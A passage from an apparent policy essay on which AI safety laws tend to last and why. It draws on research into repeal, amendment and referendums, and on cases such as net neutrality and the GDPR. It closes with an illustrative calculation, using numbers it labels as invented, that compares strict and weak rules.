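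Ragusa warns that these results cover only formal repeal, and that a government can also undo a law by amending it, withholding money or changing how agencies apply it. This limits how far the results apply to AI, because only one of the statutes in the table, Colorado's, was formally repealed. Most of the other rules lost force in ways that required less agreement.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied when Congress amends significant laws and found that those written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. According to a summary of their later project in Grantome, a database of research grants, Congress also amends laws sooner if they passed under divided government. Thrower found the opposite for executive orders, which last longer when presidents issue them while in conflict with Congress.

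Patashnik, citing Ragusa and Birkhead, told the Niskanen Center that a law passed by one party alone is more likely to be repealed than one with support from half of each party. This is compatible with Maltzman and Shipan's finding, which concerns amendment rather than repeal. Members of a broad coalition accept compromises that some of them will want to reopen, while a party that had no part in passing a law has a reason to abolish it. California, Illinois and New York have Democratic governors and legislatures, so amendments by Democrats probably threaten their frontier AI laws more than repeal by Republicans does. Within a month of passing their act, Colorado's Democrats had promised to revise it.

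A study of referendums gives more reason for optimism about how long policies last. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who summarises the study in *How long do policy changes matter*, collected more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on since 1900, all decided by 2.5 percentage points or less. Policies that barely won should resemble policies that barely lost, so later differences probably come from the vote itself. A century later, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in place, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers.

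Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. He found that policies persisted less when they later attracted more interest, and he found some signs that they also persisted less when their terms were easy to negotiate up or down. Public attention to AI has grown since most of these laws passed, and a bill's thresholds, dates and penalties are easy to adjust. AI rules should therefore be less likely to last than the average referendum policy, although greater attention could also lead legislators to tighten them.

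### Why some reforms stick

The reforms in Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* resemble AI safety rules more closely than the average federal programme does. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes them as made on behalf of the general public without support from powerful groups. They include airline deregulation, emissions trading, and changes to taxes, farm subsidies, welfare and government procurement. Patashnik argued that a reform lasts when it breaks up the existing arrangement of agencies, committees and interest groups around a policy and changes the politics of the issue.

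Airline deregulation has lasted because it soon left little of the old system to return to. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and closed many tax breaks, but it left in place the committees and lobbyists that produce such breaks. Later Congresses raised the rates and added new breaks.

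In the interview, Patashnik described warning signs that he and Kent Weaver had identified. A law is likely to run into trouble if it spreads its benefits thinly and imposes large short-term losses on a particular group. Safety rules for frontier developers fit that description almost exactly. Patashnik also discounted polls taken when a law passes, because people often know little about a law until they have felt its effects. Large polling majorities for AI safety rules may therefore be a poor guide to how long such rules will last.

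Patashnik thinks policies can become secure by creating their own supporters, while Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build support over time. Both could be right, since a few companies and professions may organise their work around a law that most voters never notice. For AI rules, the practical question is whether any such group will exist before opponents challenge the rules again.

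### Net neutrality and data protection

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) introduced them in 2015 under President Obama, reversed them in 2018 under President Trump and moved to restore them in April 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. TV Technology's *U.S. Appeals Court Strikes Down FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules* reports that the 2024 vote was 3 to 2 along party lines.

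A federal appeals court suspended the restored rules that August and struck them down on 2 January 2025, ruling that broadband is an "information service" under the Communications Act. The decision ended what *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC's Net Neutrality Rules* (Brown, Augustino and Mercer, 2025) calls the agency's "vacillations". *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) explains that the FCC now has no general role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts.

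The FCC could reverse itself so often because its rules depended on a disputed reading of an old statute. Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers had the same weakness, since it relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Such rules became even less secure in June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

State net neutrality laws survived all of this. The FCC tried to override them in 2018, but an appeals court ruled the next year that the agency could not override state rules in an area it said it had no power to regulate. That ruling could hinder officials who want to override state AI laws without a federal statute to replace them.

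The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has been much more stable. It entered into force in May 2016 and applied from May 2018, as scheduled. The AI Act set the same two-year gap for its duties on most high-risk systems, but legislators postponed them.

The GDPR has lasted partly because it replaced a 1995 directive, so regulators already existed and companies knew its main concepts. The protection of personal data is also a right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which makes outright repeal difficult. To comply with the GDPR, companies recorded what data they held, rewrote supplier contracts and, in many cases, had to appoint a data protection officer. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, estimated in 2019 that about 500,000 organisations had registered one. Those officers have a professional interest in the law's survival, and their employers have already paid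 much of the cost of complying.

Sunk costs gave the GDPR only partial protection. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to relieve more companies of record-keeping duties and to narrow the definition of personal data.

### What each design choice does

All four non-statutory rules in the table have weakened, compared with four of the nine statutes. But the chip controls, an agency regulation, went 1,158 days without loosening, longer than any of the statutes has existed. Leaders of both parties wanted the controls for most of that time. Having a rule in statute probably matters most once the rule has lost political support.

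Rules seem more likely to last when their lead times are short. SB 53's duties began about three months after it was signed, the EU's first bans after six months and its duties on general-purpose models after a year. All three held. Colorado allowed more than 20 months and the EU allowed two years for most high-risk systems, and both weakened their rules before they took effect. The diffusion rule is an exception, since companies had only four months to prepare and the Trump administration still dropped it before they had to comply. Legislators also tend to give more time for more expensive duties, which would attract opposition on any schedule.

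The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, shows the same risk outside AI. Scheffler (2024) describes how Congress and the courts repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect. One was a tax on expensive employer health plans, which economists expected to restrain costs. Congress scheduled it for 2018, postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019.

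The AI Act offers the best comparison for judging whether having standards ready helps rules last, because the same legislators wrote both the duties on general-purpose models, which had a finished code of practice, and the duties that lacked technical standards. But the duties on general-purpose models also started earlier and covered far fewer companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the standards.

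Narrow coverage reduces the number of opponents. Colorado's act applied to employers, lenders and hospitals as well as software companies, and more than 100 organisations lobbied over its revision. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of developers. These developers are rich, but they can't present themselves as small businesses, and some already did what the law required. However, a narrow law may miss the next source of danger.

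Sunset clauses can help a law pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022) argue that they affect both whether lawmakers reach the partisan compromises needed to enact a law and how long it lasts. Supporters also claim that sunsets let legislators learn from experience before deciding whether to renew a law, but Kysar (2011) doubts that temporary laws tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

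Patashnik advises putting short time limits on programmes that will quickly win strong supporters, such as dental benefits for older people, and making programmes with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible. The June 2026 federal draft reportedly put a three-year limit on its safety duties, which goes against this advice because few people would have noticed an AI audit by then, let alone campaigned to keep it.

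A rule can gain defenders by creating work for them. Illinois's annual audits will give auditing firms a reason to oppose repeal, much as the GDPR gave data protection officers one. However, auditors may also defend an audit that has stopped being useful. The beneficiaries of a policy can also fail to protect it. Ragusa thought that clean energy subsidies had a good chance of surviving the 2025–26 Congress because companies in Republican districts received them. In July 2025 Congress cut back many of those subsidies, including tax credits for electric cars and for wind and solar power, although it increased the tax credit for chip factories.

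Money that companies have already spent on compliance also protects a rule. But according to the project summary on Grantome, companies will hold back on that spending if they expect a law to be repealed or revised. Doubt about whether a rule will last can therefore make its repeal more likely, since companies that have not prepared have more to gain from it.

### A strict rule that may fall or a weak one that stays

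Scheffler attributes some of the health reform's losses to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which a choice that helps a law pass makes it easier to undo later. Legislators face a related choice over how strict to make an AI rule. The survival formula, which multiplies the chance of adoption by the chance of escaping serious weakening in each later year, can show how much that choice matters.

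Suppose a weak disclosure rule has a 70% chance of adoption and a 5% yearly risk of losing its force. A strict rule with audits and a ban on dangerous releases has a 40% chance of adoption. Its yearly risk of losing force is 30%, or 10% if its supporters have given it a short lead time and finished standards. The last column counts a year of protection only if the rule lasts to the end of that year.

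| Rule | Chance of adoption | Yearly risk | Adopted and intact after five years | Expected years of protection in the first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 5% | 54% | 3.0 |
| Strict, poorly defended | 40% | 30% | 7% | 0.8 |
| Strict, well defended | 40% | 10% | 24% | 1.5 |

On these invented numbers, the strict rule has to prevent nearly four times as much harm per year as the weak one to be the better choice if it is poorly defended, and about twice as much if it is well defended. People who think published safety plans do almost nothing could reasonably prefer the strict rule in both cases.

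A strict rule often leaves something behind when it falls, which the calculation ignores. Colorado's act became a notice law, and disclosure duties replaced New York's release ban. Suppose the strict rule is worth three units a year, the weak rule one, and the lasting remainder of a fallen strict rule also one. Over five years, the poorly defended strict rule is then worth about 3.6 units, compared with 3.0 for the weak rule and 2.3 for the same strict rule without the remainder.

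The defeat of a strict bill may not rule out a weaker law later, either. California adopted SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047, and Freitas-Groff found that policies that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. A weak law can also become a base for stricter ones. Illinois took SB 53 and New York's law as models and added annual audits. A weak law is a worse compromise if legislators treat the subject as settled once it passes, and nobody knows yet how often that will happen with AI.

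### Durability in a fast-moving field

Lasting is no advantage once a rule is outdated. Doug Fiefia's complaint about a three-year freeze on state laws, which Keith reported, applies to any fixed rule in a field that changes this quickly. For example, better training methods could make the threshold of 10^26 computing operations obsolete.

This is a good objection to permanent technical details, but a weaker one to duties such as reporting a serious incident within 72 hours, which don't depend on how a company trained its model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, recommends starting with mandatory disclosure because detailed requirements would soon fall behind the technology. That is plausible, although a duty to publish a safety plan adapts easily in part because the company decides what goes into the plan.

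Legislators could put the duty in a statute and let an agency update the numbers, as SB 1047 would have done each year with its computing threshold. But leaving too much to an agency is risky because officials who can update a rule can also reverse it, as happened with net neutrality. The statute could limit them to changes in one direction. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which would protect companies from wider coverage. A legislature more worried about missing dangerous models could allow only reductions, but the law might then cover small developers as computing gets cheaper.

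Waiting for the technology to settle is also risky, because the absence of a rule can last too. In Freitas-Groff's study, just over 60% of the policies that voters narrowly rejected were still not in place a century later. A federal law with no end date that barred state AI rules would be at least as hard to correct as an outdated safety duty.
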